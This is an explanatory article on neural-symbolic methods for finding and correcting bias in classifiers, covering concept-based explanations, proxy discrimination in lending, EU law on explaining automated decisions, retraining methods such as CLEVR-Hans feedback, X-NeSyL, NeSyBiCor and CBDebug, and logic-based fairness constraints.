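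One method the researchers tested, TCAV, measures how strongly a network's answer depends on a concept. The user has to choose the concept first and supply example images. TCAV detected the problem when the researchers included the tag or the stripes among the concepts, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they could not tell the confounded classifier's scores from those of a sound one.

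Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, so the group was more technical than the general public. The researchers warned some participants about possible confounders. The table gives the median rating for a classifier that relied on a confounder.

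| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map of important pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Training images that influenced the answer | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. Without the warning, all three kinds of explanation made people less enthusiastic about the classifier, but not enough to reject it. The warning also made people with concept scores rate a sound classifier lower, at 3 instead of 4.

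Concepts therefore helped people confirm a bias they already suspected, but did little to help them notice a new one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the more general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown confounders. VisionLogic's husky and wolf result gives this view some support. VisionLogic finds its features inside the network, so nobody has to think of the confounder in advance. But it can only highlight a region, and a person still has to recognise what is in it, which is easier for snow than for a slight blur.

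### A bias needs a name

A written rule is more strictly limited because it can mention only what is in the system's vocabulary. Similarly, the trace of Koh and colleagues' bird model could not mention a forest path because the model had no concept for one. Chiaburu and colleagues warn that a poor set of concepts leads to inaccurate or unhelpful explanations.

The same limit can hide discrimination. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender. Of the 400 who live in the north of the city, 320 belong to an ethnic minority. Of the 600 who live in the south, 60 do. In both areas, half of the minority applicants and half of the others have low incomes. The lender's network has no data on ethnicity, but it has learned to refuse people with low incomes who live in the north. It therefore refuses 160 of the 380 minority applicants (42 percent) and 40 of the 620 others (6 percent).

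If the vocabulary includes postcodes, a program can extract the exact rule:

IF low income AND northern postcode, THEN refuse

The rule has perfect fidelity but does not mention ethnicity. Postcode is a proxy, a feature that stands in for another one. The reader has to know who lives in the north to recognise the proxy. Someone from the city might object immediately, while a developer in another country might see only a reasonable concern about local house prices.

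Now suppose the vocabulary contains income and home ownership but no postcodes. Of the low-income applicants, 180 of the 200 in the north rent their homes, compared with 60 of the 300 in the south. The best rule the program can find is this:

IF low income AND rents, THEN refuse

The rule gives a different result from the network for 20 northern homeowners and 60 southern renters, so its fidelity is 92 percent. Even an expert on discrimination might accept it, because it sounds like ordinary caution about credit. But the network does not use home ownership at all.

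An auditor with data on applicants' ethnicity could still discover the unequal outcome by counting refusals, but the count would not identify the postcode as the cause. To identify it, someone would have to suspect the postcode and add it to the vocabulary, much as Adebayo and colleagues had to include the hospital tag among their concepts.

### What European law asks for

The refused applicants may also have a legal right to an explanation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated them a poor risk.

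The Court ruled that the customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

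A short rule could meet the ruling's demand for a concise explanation, although the ruling does not require symbols or rules. The Court's suggestion also resembles the contrasts that Miller describes. The requirement implied by the word "actually" is harder to meet. In the example without postcodes, the lender could tell a northern renter that they would have got the loan if they had owned their home. The renter would understand this, but it would be false, because the network would have refused them anyway.

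## How is a biased rule corrected once it is found?

Suppose a developer extracts rules from an image classifier and finds IF snow, THEN wolf. Deleting the extracted rule does not stop the classifier from using snow. If the rules themselves make the decisions, deleting one does change the decisions, but the snowy photographs are then classified by the next matching rule, which may be no better. In a concept bottleneck model, a user can set "snow" to zero for a single photograph. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that this corrects one answer, and the model repeats the error on the next image.

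A lasting correction usually means retraining the network with extra information about which reasons are acceptable. Methods differ in how much of this information a person must supply, which part of the system they change, and whether anyone has tested the result on images where the bias no longer helps.

### Feedback on concepts instead of pixels

In explanatory interactive learning, a user marks what is wrong with a network's explanation of a decision. The network then trains again with a penalty for explanations that conflict with the feedback. The explanation is often a heat map over an image, so the user can mark regions that should or should not affect the decision.

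Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, argue that this fails when the wrong reason and the right one are in the same part of the image. In their first example, each handwritten digit has its own colour in the training images, but the colours are mixed up in the test images. A simple network got all the training digits right but only 23 percent of the test digits. It classified a zero in the colour of the training nines as a nine, even though the heat map correctly highlighted the zero. The network was using the digit's colour instead of its shape, so there was no region for a user to mark as irrelevant.

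To study the problem in scenes with several objects, Stammer and colleagues created CLEVR-Hans. They named it after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues. The images are computer-generated and show simple objects that vary in shape, size, colour, material and position. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

- **Class 1** images contain a large cube and a large cylinder. In training, the large cube is always gray.
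- **Class 2** images contain a small metal cube and a small sphere. In training, the small sphere is always metal.
- **Class 3** images contain a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere. This class has no confounder.

Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images with the same confounders, and 750 test images in which the cube's colour and the sphere's material vary. A network that relies on gray will therefore do well in validation but badly on the test. A heat map cannot reveal that the network relies on gray, because the gray covers the same pixels as the cube. The larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, four of them with confounders.

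The system that Stammer and colleagues tested has two parts. A detector lists the objects in the image as a table, with a row for each object and columns for its properties. A second network reads the table and chooses the class. To explain a decision, a program gives each cell of the table an importance score using a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a table of zeros, moves gradually to the real values, and adds up how much each cell changes the score for the class along the way:

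*IGⱼ* = *zⱼ* × ∫₀¹ ∂*g*(*αz*)/∂*zⱼ* d*α*

Here *z* is the table, *zⱼ* is one of its cells, and *g* is the second network's score for the class. A high value for "gray" in the cube's row would show that the decision depended on the cube's color, which the heat map did not show. Because a neural network does the reasoning, the result is a set of estimated scores and not a written rule.

Feedback takes the form of a matching table *A*, with a 1 in each cell that should count and a 0 everywhere else. The penalty compares it with the importance scores *e*:

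*L* = Σ (*A_d* − *e_d*)²

where the sum runs over the cells *d*. Suppose the feedback gives "large" and "cube" a 1 and "gray" a 0, while the network's scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. The penalty is 0.4² + 0.7² + 0.9² = 1.46. If retraining changes the scores to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.03. Training minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and the usual classification loss.

For comparison, Stammer and colleagues also gave a plain convolutional network outlines of the relevant objects as visual feedback. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

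| System | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Plain network, visual feedback | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Neural-symbolic system | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Neural-symbolic system, symbolic feedback | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

Visual feedback moved the plain network's heat maps onto the right objects but barely changed its test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3. On CLEVR-Hans7, it raised accuracy by almost five points.

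The neural-symbolic system also relied on the confounders before correction, losing 17 points between validation and test on CLEVR-Hans3. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) reports a similar drop for another system that learns named concepts, so having symbols is not enough to prevent the problem. The neural-symbolic system started well ahead of the plain network, but the comparison isn't quite equal because Stammer and colleagues had already trained its detector on CLEVR images with labels for the objects' properties.

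Symbolic feedback then raised accuracy by nearly ten points on CLEVR-Hans3. It also reduced the difference between the importance scores and the true class rules by 73 percent on CLEVR-Hans3 and 54 percent on CLEVR-Hans7. When the second network received a perfect table instead of the detector's output, its test accuracy after feedback was almost perfect, so most of the remaining errors probably came from the detector.

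### The rule "ignore gray"

These gains required very generous feedback, in which a simulated user supplied the complete, correct rule for each class. Someone who already knows that class 1 means a large cube and a large cylinder could give that rule and the detected objects to a reasoner instead of training the second network.

Stammer and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which the user knows only that gray should never matter. The penalty then depends on how much the network's outputs change when the "gray" cells change slightly, and it is zero if gray makes no difference. A single instruction covers every image, so the user does not have to correct explanations one at a time.

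This instruction raised test accuracy on class 1 from 53.0 to 83.5 percent, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 percent. Since the classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to about 83 percent. Stammer and colleagues call the overall gain minor and do not discuss this loss. Results varied by six to eight points between runs, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but the correction seems to have lowered accuracy on classes where gray was never the confounder.

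The instruction also did not affect the metal spheres of class 2, because nobody had mentioned them. Stammer and colleagues expected similar methods to work on real photographs but did not test this.

Others have tried to avoid the confounders without correcting the system afterwards. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) describes a system, NEUMANN, that achieves high accuracy on CLEVR-Hans. Its detector was pretrained on CLEVR images and people carefully designed its background knowledge, so it also depends on human judgement about what matters, made before training.

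*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) uses no user feedback. It trains three networks, Merlin, Morgana and Arthur, in a game. Merlin selects a few concepts that should help Arthur classify the image correctly, and Morgana selects concepts that should mislead it. Arthur receives only the selected concepts and can decline to answer. Turan and colleagues report that this reduces reliance on confounders, although they did not design the method for that purpose. The method is unlikely to remove a confounder that has no exceptions in the training data. For example, if every large cube in class 1 is gray during training, Merlin can select "gray" and Arthur will usually classify the image correctly.

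### Matching an expert's knowledge graph

The corrections to CLEVR-Hans required either a rule for each class or a known confounder. In *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology*, Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2021) instead write down what experts know about a subject and penalise the network whenever its reasons differ from this knowledge. Their project was on the monuments that Greybox XAI later classified.

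The study used 1,092 photographs of building facades in four styles: Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. Art experts had marked 14 kinds of parts in the photographs, such as pointed arches and broken pediments. The knowledge graph links each kind of part to the style or styles it is typical of, so it links pointed arches to Gothic.

The classifier, EXPLANet, works in two stages. A detector finds the parts in a photograph and gives each a confidence score, and a program adds up the scores for each kind of part. Two horseshoe arches with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 would give a total of 1.6. A small network then uses the 14 totals to choose the style.

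Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues use SHAP to estimate how much each part contributed to each style. A positive value means that the part counted in favour of the style, and a negative value means that it counted against. The **misattribution function** compares this contribution with the graph:

*β* = max(0, −*K* × *S*)

*S* is the part's contribution to the photograph's true style. *K* is 1 if the graph links the part to that style and −1 if it does not. Suppose the detector finds a trefoil arch, a Gothic feature, in a photograph of a Renaissance building, so *K* is −1. If the arch contributed 0.04 in favour of Renaissance, *β* is 0.04, but if it contributed 0.04 against, *β* is 0. Parts that the detector did not find receive no penalty.

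The training procedure SHAP-Backprop increases the detector's loss by multiplying it by 1 + *β* in the linear version or by *e^β* in the exponential version. Each detected part can have its own multiplier, or the largest multiplier can apply to the whole photograph.

Penalising the detector is odd, since the small classifier decides what each part counts for. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues found, for instance, that flat arches counted towards Renaissance, although the graph links them only to the Hispanic-Muslim style. If the detector had identified those arches correctly, training it harder on them would not address the mistake. The researchers reason that repeated detection errors can lead to wrong associations. They mention penalising the classifier as another possibility but did not try it.

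### Does a closer match mean a better classifier?

To measure the match, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues draw a second graph for each test photograph. It links a part to a style if the part was present and counted in favour of the style, or if the part was absent and its absence counted against the style. Small and large contributions produce the same link. The **graph edit distance** is the number of links that differ between this graph and the experts' graph for the same parts. An average of 0.93 means almost one wrong or missing link per photograph.

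| Training | Accuracy | Distance from the experts' graph |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.8% | 0.93 |
| Linear, separate parts | 86.3% | 0.69 |
| Exponential, separate parts | 88.6% | 1.16 |
| Linear, whole photograph | 87.2% | 0.55 |
| Exponential, whole photograph | 88.6% | 1.09 |

With the linear weighting for whole photographs, the distance from the experts' graph fell from 0.93 to 0.55 and accuracy rose slightly. The gain in accuracy amounts to one photograph in a test set of about 219, a fifth of the data, though the paper presents the result as an improvement in both explainability and performance. The two exponential versions were the most accurate, with about four more correct answers than the uncorrected system, but they moved further from the experts' graph.

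Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues think the exponential versions did worse on distance because they concentrate on extreme mistakes. That could be true if some values of *β* are large. But the paper prints all the contributions for only one photograph, and none of them is larger than 0.16 in either direction. At that value, the linear multiplier is 1.16 and the exponential one is 1.17, a difference that hardly seems enough to explain distances of 0.55 and 1.09. Chance differences between training runs may have contributed, and the paper gives only one figure for each setting.

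Switching to a different detector, without any correction, gave a distance of 0.86 and an accuracy of 90.4 percent, which was higher than any corrected version achieved.

The researchers repeated the experiment on PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals with their parts labeled. All four corrections made the detector worse. Only the linear version for whole photographs brought the system closer to the knowledge graph, reducing the distance from 0.45 to 0.42, but its accuracy fell from 82.4 to 80.3 percent.

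Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues partly blame the labels, because PASCAL-Part uses "leg" for both people and sheep. If the detector reports a sheep's legs in the background of a photograph of a person, the graph counts them as proper evidence for "person" and there is no penalty.

The experts' graph is also a doubtful standard, since on its own it classified little more than half the monuments correctly. The graph may still be correct, because it records only which parts are typical of a style, not how much each should count. But a system could agree with it more closely by ignoring useful, legitimate evidence. The monument photographs also had no known confounder, so the experiment measured agreement with experts, not whether the method removes a bias.

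### Retraining a network to stop using the sky

*A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues, 2024) describes a third method, NeSyBiCor. It uses a program called NeSyFOLD to extract rules from the network. A person then specifies which concepts are good or bad reasons for each class, and the method retrains the network accordingly.

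Their main example is a network that tells desert roads from streets. One of its rules classifies an image as a desert road if a filter named "sky" is on. The researchers listed "sky" and "building" as undesired concepts for desert roads, and "ground", "sand" and "desert" as desired ones. The network has no single unit for the concept of sky, so the method first has to translate the word into numbers:

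1. It finds the filters that have "sky" in their names and count towards "desert road" in the rules. There are two, which might respond to a clear blue sky and an evening sky.
2. For each filter, it takes the ten training images that activate the filter most and writes each feature map as a list of numbers. It then averages the ten lists.
3. It averages the results for the two filters. This gives the concept vector for "sky".

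The network then trains for another 50 rounds with an additional **similarity loss**:

*L* = Σ [*λ_B* Σ cos(*r*, *b*) − *λ_G* Σ cos(*r*, *g*)]

The outer sum covers every filter's output *r* for every training image. The inner sums cover the concept vectors, *b* for undesired concepts and *g* for desired ones. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss therefore rises when a filter's output resembles the vector for "sky" and falls when it resembles the one for "sand". Padalkar and colleagues set *λ_B* to 0.05 and *λ_G* to 0.001, which gives avoiding undesired concepts 50 times the weight of learning desired ones.

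A network that can no longer use a clear sky may start to use dense clouds instead. NeSyBiCor therefore recalibrates its concept vectors every five rounds. It extracts a new set of rules, looks for filters that now respond to an undesired or desired concept, and averages their vectors with the old ones. If no filter in the rules has the concept in its name, NeSyBiCor has no vector for that concept and cannot correct the network's use of it.

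The concept vectors have a weakness that the paper does not discuss. A feature map shows where a filter responded and how strongly, but not what it responded to. In a map with only four positions, two at the top of the image and two at the bottom, the vector for "sky" might be (4, 4, 0, 0). A filter with the output (2, 2, 0, 0) would then have a similarity of 1, whether it responded to sky, treetops or a roof. A filter with the output (0, 0, 3, 3) would have a similarity of 0, even if it responded to the sky reflected in a puddle. The loss may therefore partly train filters not to respond to the top of the image.

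### How well did the retraining work?

Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyBiCor on six sets of scenes, with 4,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. They measured how often the extracted rules used an undesired concept to reach a decision. Each cell in the table shows the values before and after retraining, and accuracy refers to the rules, not the network.

| Scenes | Decisions using undesired concepts | Accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions |
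|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 11% → 0% | 92% → 93% | 92% → 88% | 23 → 6 |
| Desert road, street | 46% → 0% | 97% → 97% | 97% → 96% | 10 → 4 |
| Desert road, highway | 46% → 36% | 86% → 86% | 91% → 77% | 27 → 6 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 66% → 47% | 86% → 78% | 87% → 74% | 41 → 11 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 36% → 1% | 91% → 93% | 93% → 86% | 23 → 9 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 67% → 29% | 79% → 74% | 82% → 78% | 51 → 24 |
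| Average | 45% → 19% | 89% → 87% | 90% → 83% | 29 → 10 |

The method worked as intended for desert roads and streets. The rule about the sky disappeared, and the new rules used a filter for ground and road to identify desert roads. Accuracy did not drop, and fidelity fell by only one point.

Other results were much weaker. With driveways and highways included, the corrected rules still contained IF sky, THEN desert road. For desert roads and highways, they were as follows, in order:

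1. IF trees, THEN highway.
2. IF ground, THEN desert road.
3. IF NOT road (filter 4), THEN desert road.
4. IF NOT road (filter 1), THEN highway.
5. IF NOT road (filter 2), THEN highway.

Trees were on the list of undesired concepts for highways, yet the first rule is about trees. The last two rules recognise a highway by the absence of something called "road". The filters presumably respond to different kinds of road surface, but a reader cannot tell this from their names. These rules are much shorter than the original 27 conditions, but not obviously easier to understand.

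The fall in fidelity makes the main result harder to interpret. Padalkar and colleagues counted undesired concepts in the rules, not in the network. After retraining, the answers given by the rules for desert roads and highways differed from the network's on 23 percent of test images, up from 9 percent before. The network could still be using the sky in ways that the on-or-off rules no longer capture. The researchers used NeSyFOLD both to guide the retraining and to evaluate it, so anything it missed would have gone uncorrected and unnoticed. They also counted the concepts on training images, but measured accuracy and fidelity on test images.

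A stronger test would use photographs from another source, in which the sky no longer helps to identify a desert road. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that a network that loses accuracy on the original images might gain accuracy on such photographs, but they did not test this. Without that test, a fall in accuracy from 86 to 78 percent for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens could mean that the network had stopped relying on biased features or that it had simply become worse.

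The method is also tied to convolutional networks, since a vision transformer may have no equivalent of the "sky" filter to retrain.

### Testing a correction where the bias no longer helps

Enouen and Galhotra's 2025 method, CBDebug, comes closer to such a test. It corrects concept bottleneck models that find their own concepts, either as typical patches of training images or as short text descriptions. An expert reviews the concepts and removes any that should not affect the model's decisions, such as "beach" or "grass" in a model that identifies birds.

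Removing a concept may not be enough. Another concept can carry the same information, as "blue" might do for water, and a model that relied heavily on the background may perform badly without it. Enouen and Galhotra therefore retrain the model in three steps:

1. **Label.** The model's own scores for the removed concepts show how strongly each training image displays them. Nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.
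2. **Reweight.** Images that go against the bias count more in training, and images that fit it count less.
3. **Augment.** A program alters some of the images that fit the bias, for example by adding a picture of bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on water.

The weights come from a comparison between the real training data and a copy with the class labels shuffled. Shuffling breaks the link between bird and background. A small classifier learns to tell the two versions apart, and if it gives an image a probability *η* of coming from the shuffled version, the weight is

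*u* = *η* / (1 − *η*)

Suppose there are 50 waterbirds, 45 of them on water, and 50 landbirds, 45 of them on land. After shuffling, each of the four combinations of bird and background would contain about 25 images. With an ideal classifier, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 25/45 ≈ 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 25/5 = 5. The 45 common images and the five rare ones in each class now have the same total weight, so the background no longer helps the model predict the bird. The method includes the augmentation step because training becomes unstable when a few images carry so much weight.

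Enouen and Galhotra evaluated CBDebug on benchmarks with known confounders, using feedback from people and from a language model. Their main measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of images that the model classifies least accurately. In the bird example, that group would probably be one with an unusual background. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by up to 26 percent over the original model and did better than earlier retraining methods.

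This is more direct evidence than a change in the extracted rules, because a model that still depended on the background would do badly on those images. But the 26 percent is the best case, and the researchers chose benchmarks whose confounders were already known. The correction also depends on the model's own concept scores, so if its score for "beach" misses half the beaches, the weights will be wrong for the images it misses.

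### Who has to know the right reason?

All these methods need somebody to decide what counts as a good reason, but they ask for different kinds of knowledge.

| Method | What a person supplies | What retraining changes | Tested where the confounder no longer helps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stammer and colleagues | The full rule for each class, or one concept to ignore | The network that reasons about the objects | Yes, on computer-generated scenes |
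| X-NeSyL | A graph of the parts typical of each style | The part detector | No |
| NeSyBiCor | Good and bad concepts for each class | The network's filters | No |
| CBDebug | Bad concepts for the whole task | The concepts and the final classifier | Yes, on benchmarks with known confounders |

Listing bad reasons is the easiest option for the user. Someone who sees the rule IF snow, THEN wolf can reject snow as a reason without being able to describe a wolf. But the correction covers only what the user has noticed. It works best for biases people already suspect, and Adebayo and colleagues found that people often miss the others. The network may also start using a different improper reason, so NeSyBiCor has to keep checking for new forms of an unwanted concept such as sky.

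A list of good reasons can catch confounders that nobody has thought of. In X-NeSyL, any part not linked to a style counts as a bad reason for that style, and the full class rules for CLEVR-Hans exclude gray without mentioning it. The masks used to correct the captioning network worked similarly, since the network was not supposed to use anything outside the person's outline. But such a list only covers things that have a symbol in the system. It can also exclude good evidence that the experts forgot, and the poor accuracy of the art historians' graph suggests this risk is real.

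Whether a concept is a good reason for a classification sometimes depends on the class. In NeSyBiCor's lists, "building" is a bad reason to call something a desert road but a good reason to call it a street. CBDebug users can't make this distinction because they must accept or reject each concept for the whole task.

People may also disagree about which concepts belong on the lists. Padalkar and colleagues chose their own, and someone else might consider a wide, empty sky a fair reason to identify a scene as a desert. They warn that banning an essential concept, such as "bed" for bedrooms, would probably make the network less accurate. Neither they nor Stammer and colleagues nor Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues tested what happens when the feedback is wrong.

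Choosing between a list of banned reasons and a list of permitted ones is harder in a case like the lender's. If the lender bans postcodes, the retrained network may use the branch where people applied, which gives much the same information. A list of permitted reasons would exclude both, but the lender would have to know in advance every fact that should count in predicting whether someone will repay a loan.

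## Can fairness be imposed as a logical rule?

To correct a network through feedback on concepts, someone has to name a reason that should or should not affect its decisions. A lender may know that its network refuses one group more often than another without knowing which reason is at fault. It can instead write the result it wants as a logical formula, such as "applicants from both groups are treated alike", and train the network to make the formula true. The formula applies to the network's decisions but doesn't specify how the network reaches them.

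### Two definitions of fairness

"Treated alike" needs an exact meaning. **Demographic parity** requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group:

P(approve | group A) = P(approve | group B)

If a lender approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, the gap is 20 percentage points. A related measure, disparate impact, divides the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 0.67 here. A common industry rule of thumb is that this ratio should be at least 0.8.

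*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) introduced **counterfactual fairness**, under which a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to the other group. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2026) give the example of a woman applying to law school. Her counterfactual needs the grades and test scores she would have had as a man, not just "male" in place of "female" in her file, because gender may have influenced those scores through the way society treats women. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) explains that only the facts that do not depend on gender should stay fixed.

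Somebody therefore has to draw a causal diagram of which facts influence which others, and a program then estimates the new values. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) points out that counterfactuals are generally unobservable, so nobody can compare the estimates with what would have happened.

### From a rule to a degree of truth

In ordinary logic, a formula is either true or false, so training can't make it gradually truer. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) describes a network that instead assigns each formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Let *D*(*x*) stand for "approve applicant *x*". If the network's approval score for an applicant is 0.9, *D*(*x*) is true to degree 0.9 for that applicant.

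The logical words become arithmetic. For statements with degrees of truth *u* and *v*, Heilmann and colleagues use these formulas:

- *u* AND *v*: *uv*
- IF *u*, THEN *v*: 1 − *u* + *uv*
- FOR ALL: 1 − ((1/*n*) Σ (1 − *uᵢ*)*ᵖ*)^(1/*p*)

A fairness rule for two similar applicants from different groups is *D*(*x*) ↔ *D*(*y*), which means that the network approves one if and only if it approves the other. This amounts to two IF–THEN statements joined by AND:

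(1 − *u* + *uv*) × (1 − *v* + *uv*)

With scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the degree of truth is 0.46 × 0.96 ≈ 0.44. If training raises the lower score to 0.8, the degree of truth rises to 0.82 × 0.92 ≈ 0.75. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase this value, along with the truth of other formulas that require correct answers on the training data.

The FOR ALL formula combines the degrees of truth of many pairs into one, and *p* determines how much the worst pairs count. If two pairs have degrees of 0.9 and 0.5, the result is their average, 0.70, when *p* is 1. It is 0.64 when *p* is 2, and it approaches 0.5 as *p* grows. A developer can therefore set *p* low to aim for fairness on average, or high to focus on the pairs that fare worst.

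However, the degree of truth depends on the network's confidence as well as on equal treatment. If two applicants both score 0.5, the rule's degree of truth is 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56, but if they score 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.75. Training can therefore raise the fairness rule's degree of truth partly by making the network more confident.

### Querying a network before adding rules

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, used such formulas to examine a trained network and then correct it:

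1. They train the network on the data alone.
2. They query it by calculating the degree of truth of a formula, for example one about how it treats men and women with similar finances.
3. If the result is below a chosen threshold, they add the formula to the knowledge base. They also use SHAP to estimate which inputs contribute to a gap between groups.
4. They continue training from the saved weights and query the network again.

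Wagner and d'Avila Garcez first tried this on simulated loan applicants. Men and women were equally creditworthy, but reporting errors in women's records had led the network to treat the two groups differently. They divided each gender into five bands by true creditworthiness and added a rule for each band requiring the same prediction for women and men. The disparity fell from 0.64 to less than 0.001. They acknowledge that such an ideal measure of similarity may be impractical. A real lender would not know its applicants' true creditworthiness.

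They then used three public data sets. Wagner (2022), in *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned*, gives their sizes.

| Data set | What the network predicts | Protected attribute | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income | Gender | 45,222 |
| German | Credit risk | Gender | 1,000 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Race | 6,172 |

Before the correction, the fairness rules had a degree of truth below 0.5. Disparate impact was 0.4 or lower on all three data sets, and the parity gap was at least 3 points. After retraining, the networks met the thresholds that an earlier study of fair neural networks had proposed for both measures. Their accuracy was on average 7.1 percent higher than that of the earlier study's network. Both methods impose fairness, so this comparison does not show how much accuracy the original network lost when the rules were imposed.

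The real data had no measure of true creditworthiness, so Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used the network's own scores to decide who was similar. They sorted each group into fifths by score and matched the fifths by rank. The top fifth of women should get the same predictions as the top fifth of men. This pushes the network towards parity, but it relies on the network's ranking within each group. If the network had ranked women with career breaks lowest among women for no good reason, they could still rank lowest after the correction.

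Wagner's thesis also notes that these queries and rules can refer only to the network's inputs and outputs, which severely limits what a user can do with them. A later chapter therefore links formulas to concepts inside the network.

### Rules about counterfactuals

Heilmann and colleagues applied the same method to individuals. Their rule is *D*(*x*) ↔ *D*(*x′*), where *x′* is the counterfactual version of person *x*. A separate neural network estimates the counterfactuals from the data and a causal diagram. The researchers also tried a version with one rule for each subgroup, such as Black women.

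The measure of unfairness was the average squared difference between the network's prediction for a person and its prediction for that person's counterfactual. A value of 0.16 would mean a typical difference of 0.4, since 0.4² = 0.16.

| Data set | Measure | No fairness rule | One rule for everyone | One rule per subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (gender) | Accuracy | 78.2% | 75.8% | 81.2% |
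| Adult (gender) | Unfairness | 0.160 | 0.065 | 0.055 |
| COMPAS (race) | Accuracy | 67.1% | 67.5% | 65.1% |
| COMPAS (race) | Unfairness | 0.156 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

The rules cut unfairness by more than half in every case, and accuracy changed by at most three points in either direction. With a single rule on the Adult data, white men gained the most, while most women gained only slightly and the results for one small subgroup of women got worse. Using separate rules mostly prevented this.

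Another network trained on the real people and their counterfactuals, without a fairness rule. Its unfairness was 0.074 on Adult and 0.072 on COMPAS, so the rule helped beyond what the extra data did alone. But the main tests estimated counterfactuals the same way as the training, so if the causal diagram is wrong, a network can score well on this measure and still treat people differently because of their gender or race.

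The logic may matter less than the requirement it expresses. Kestel and Kern (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, used data on public health insurance to compare a logical formula with a numerical penalty for the same requirement. They created counterfactuals by switching only the recorded race. The parity gap fell from 13.0 points to 8.8 with the formula and 9.1 with the penalty, while accuracy stayed at about 79 percent. Kestel and Kern think the advantage of logic is convenience, since a user can add or remove a requirement without working out a new penalty.

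### Stating how the data became biased

In *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2026), the developer writes a short ProbLog program describing how the training data became biased, and does not have to choose a definition of fairness. The network trains through this program using DeepProbLog, the language that Manhaeve and colleagues used to add handwritten digits.

One of their templates covers labels that people have wrongly turned negative for one group. Suppose loan officers refused some applicants from a poor neighbourhood who could have repaid. The program contains this rule:

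IF the applicant can repay AND the officer is not prejudiced, THEN the record shows an approval

Let *h* be the network's estimate that an applicant can repay, and *n* the probability that prejudice turns a deserved approval into a refusal. The probability of a recorded approval is then

*h* × (1 − *n*)

The full template also has a probability *q* that someone who cannot repay gets an approval anyway, which adds (1 − *h*) × *q*.

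If 80 of 100 similar applicants from this neighbourhood could repay, and the officers wrongly refused 30 percent of those 80, the records would show 56 approvals. An ordinary network trained on these records would learn a probability of 0.56. With the program in place, training compares the records with 0.7 × *h*, which equals 0.56 only if *h* is 0.8, so the network learns the true rate from biased labels. After training, the lender can drop the program and use *h* directly.

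A lender cannot determine the rate of prejudice from the records alone. Fifty-six approvals are equally consistent with 56 good applicants and no prejudice. If the lender assumed a rate of 30 percent in that case, the network would overestimate how many people could repay. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest estimating the rate from existing studies or a small sample with both biased and correct labels. They calculate that estimating it to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence requires 184 people from the affected group whose correct label is positive.

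On simulated data with known rates of bias, ProbLog4Fairness was about as accurate and fair as a network trained on correct labels. When the true rate of bias was 30 percent, results were best if the program used that figure, but small errors in the figure did little harm. In some simulations, the groups also differed for legitimate reasons. ProbLog4Fairness removed only the bias, while the other correction methods removed the legitimate difference as well.

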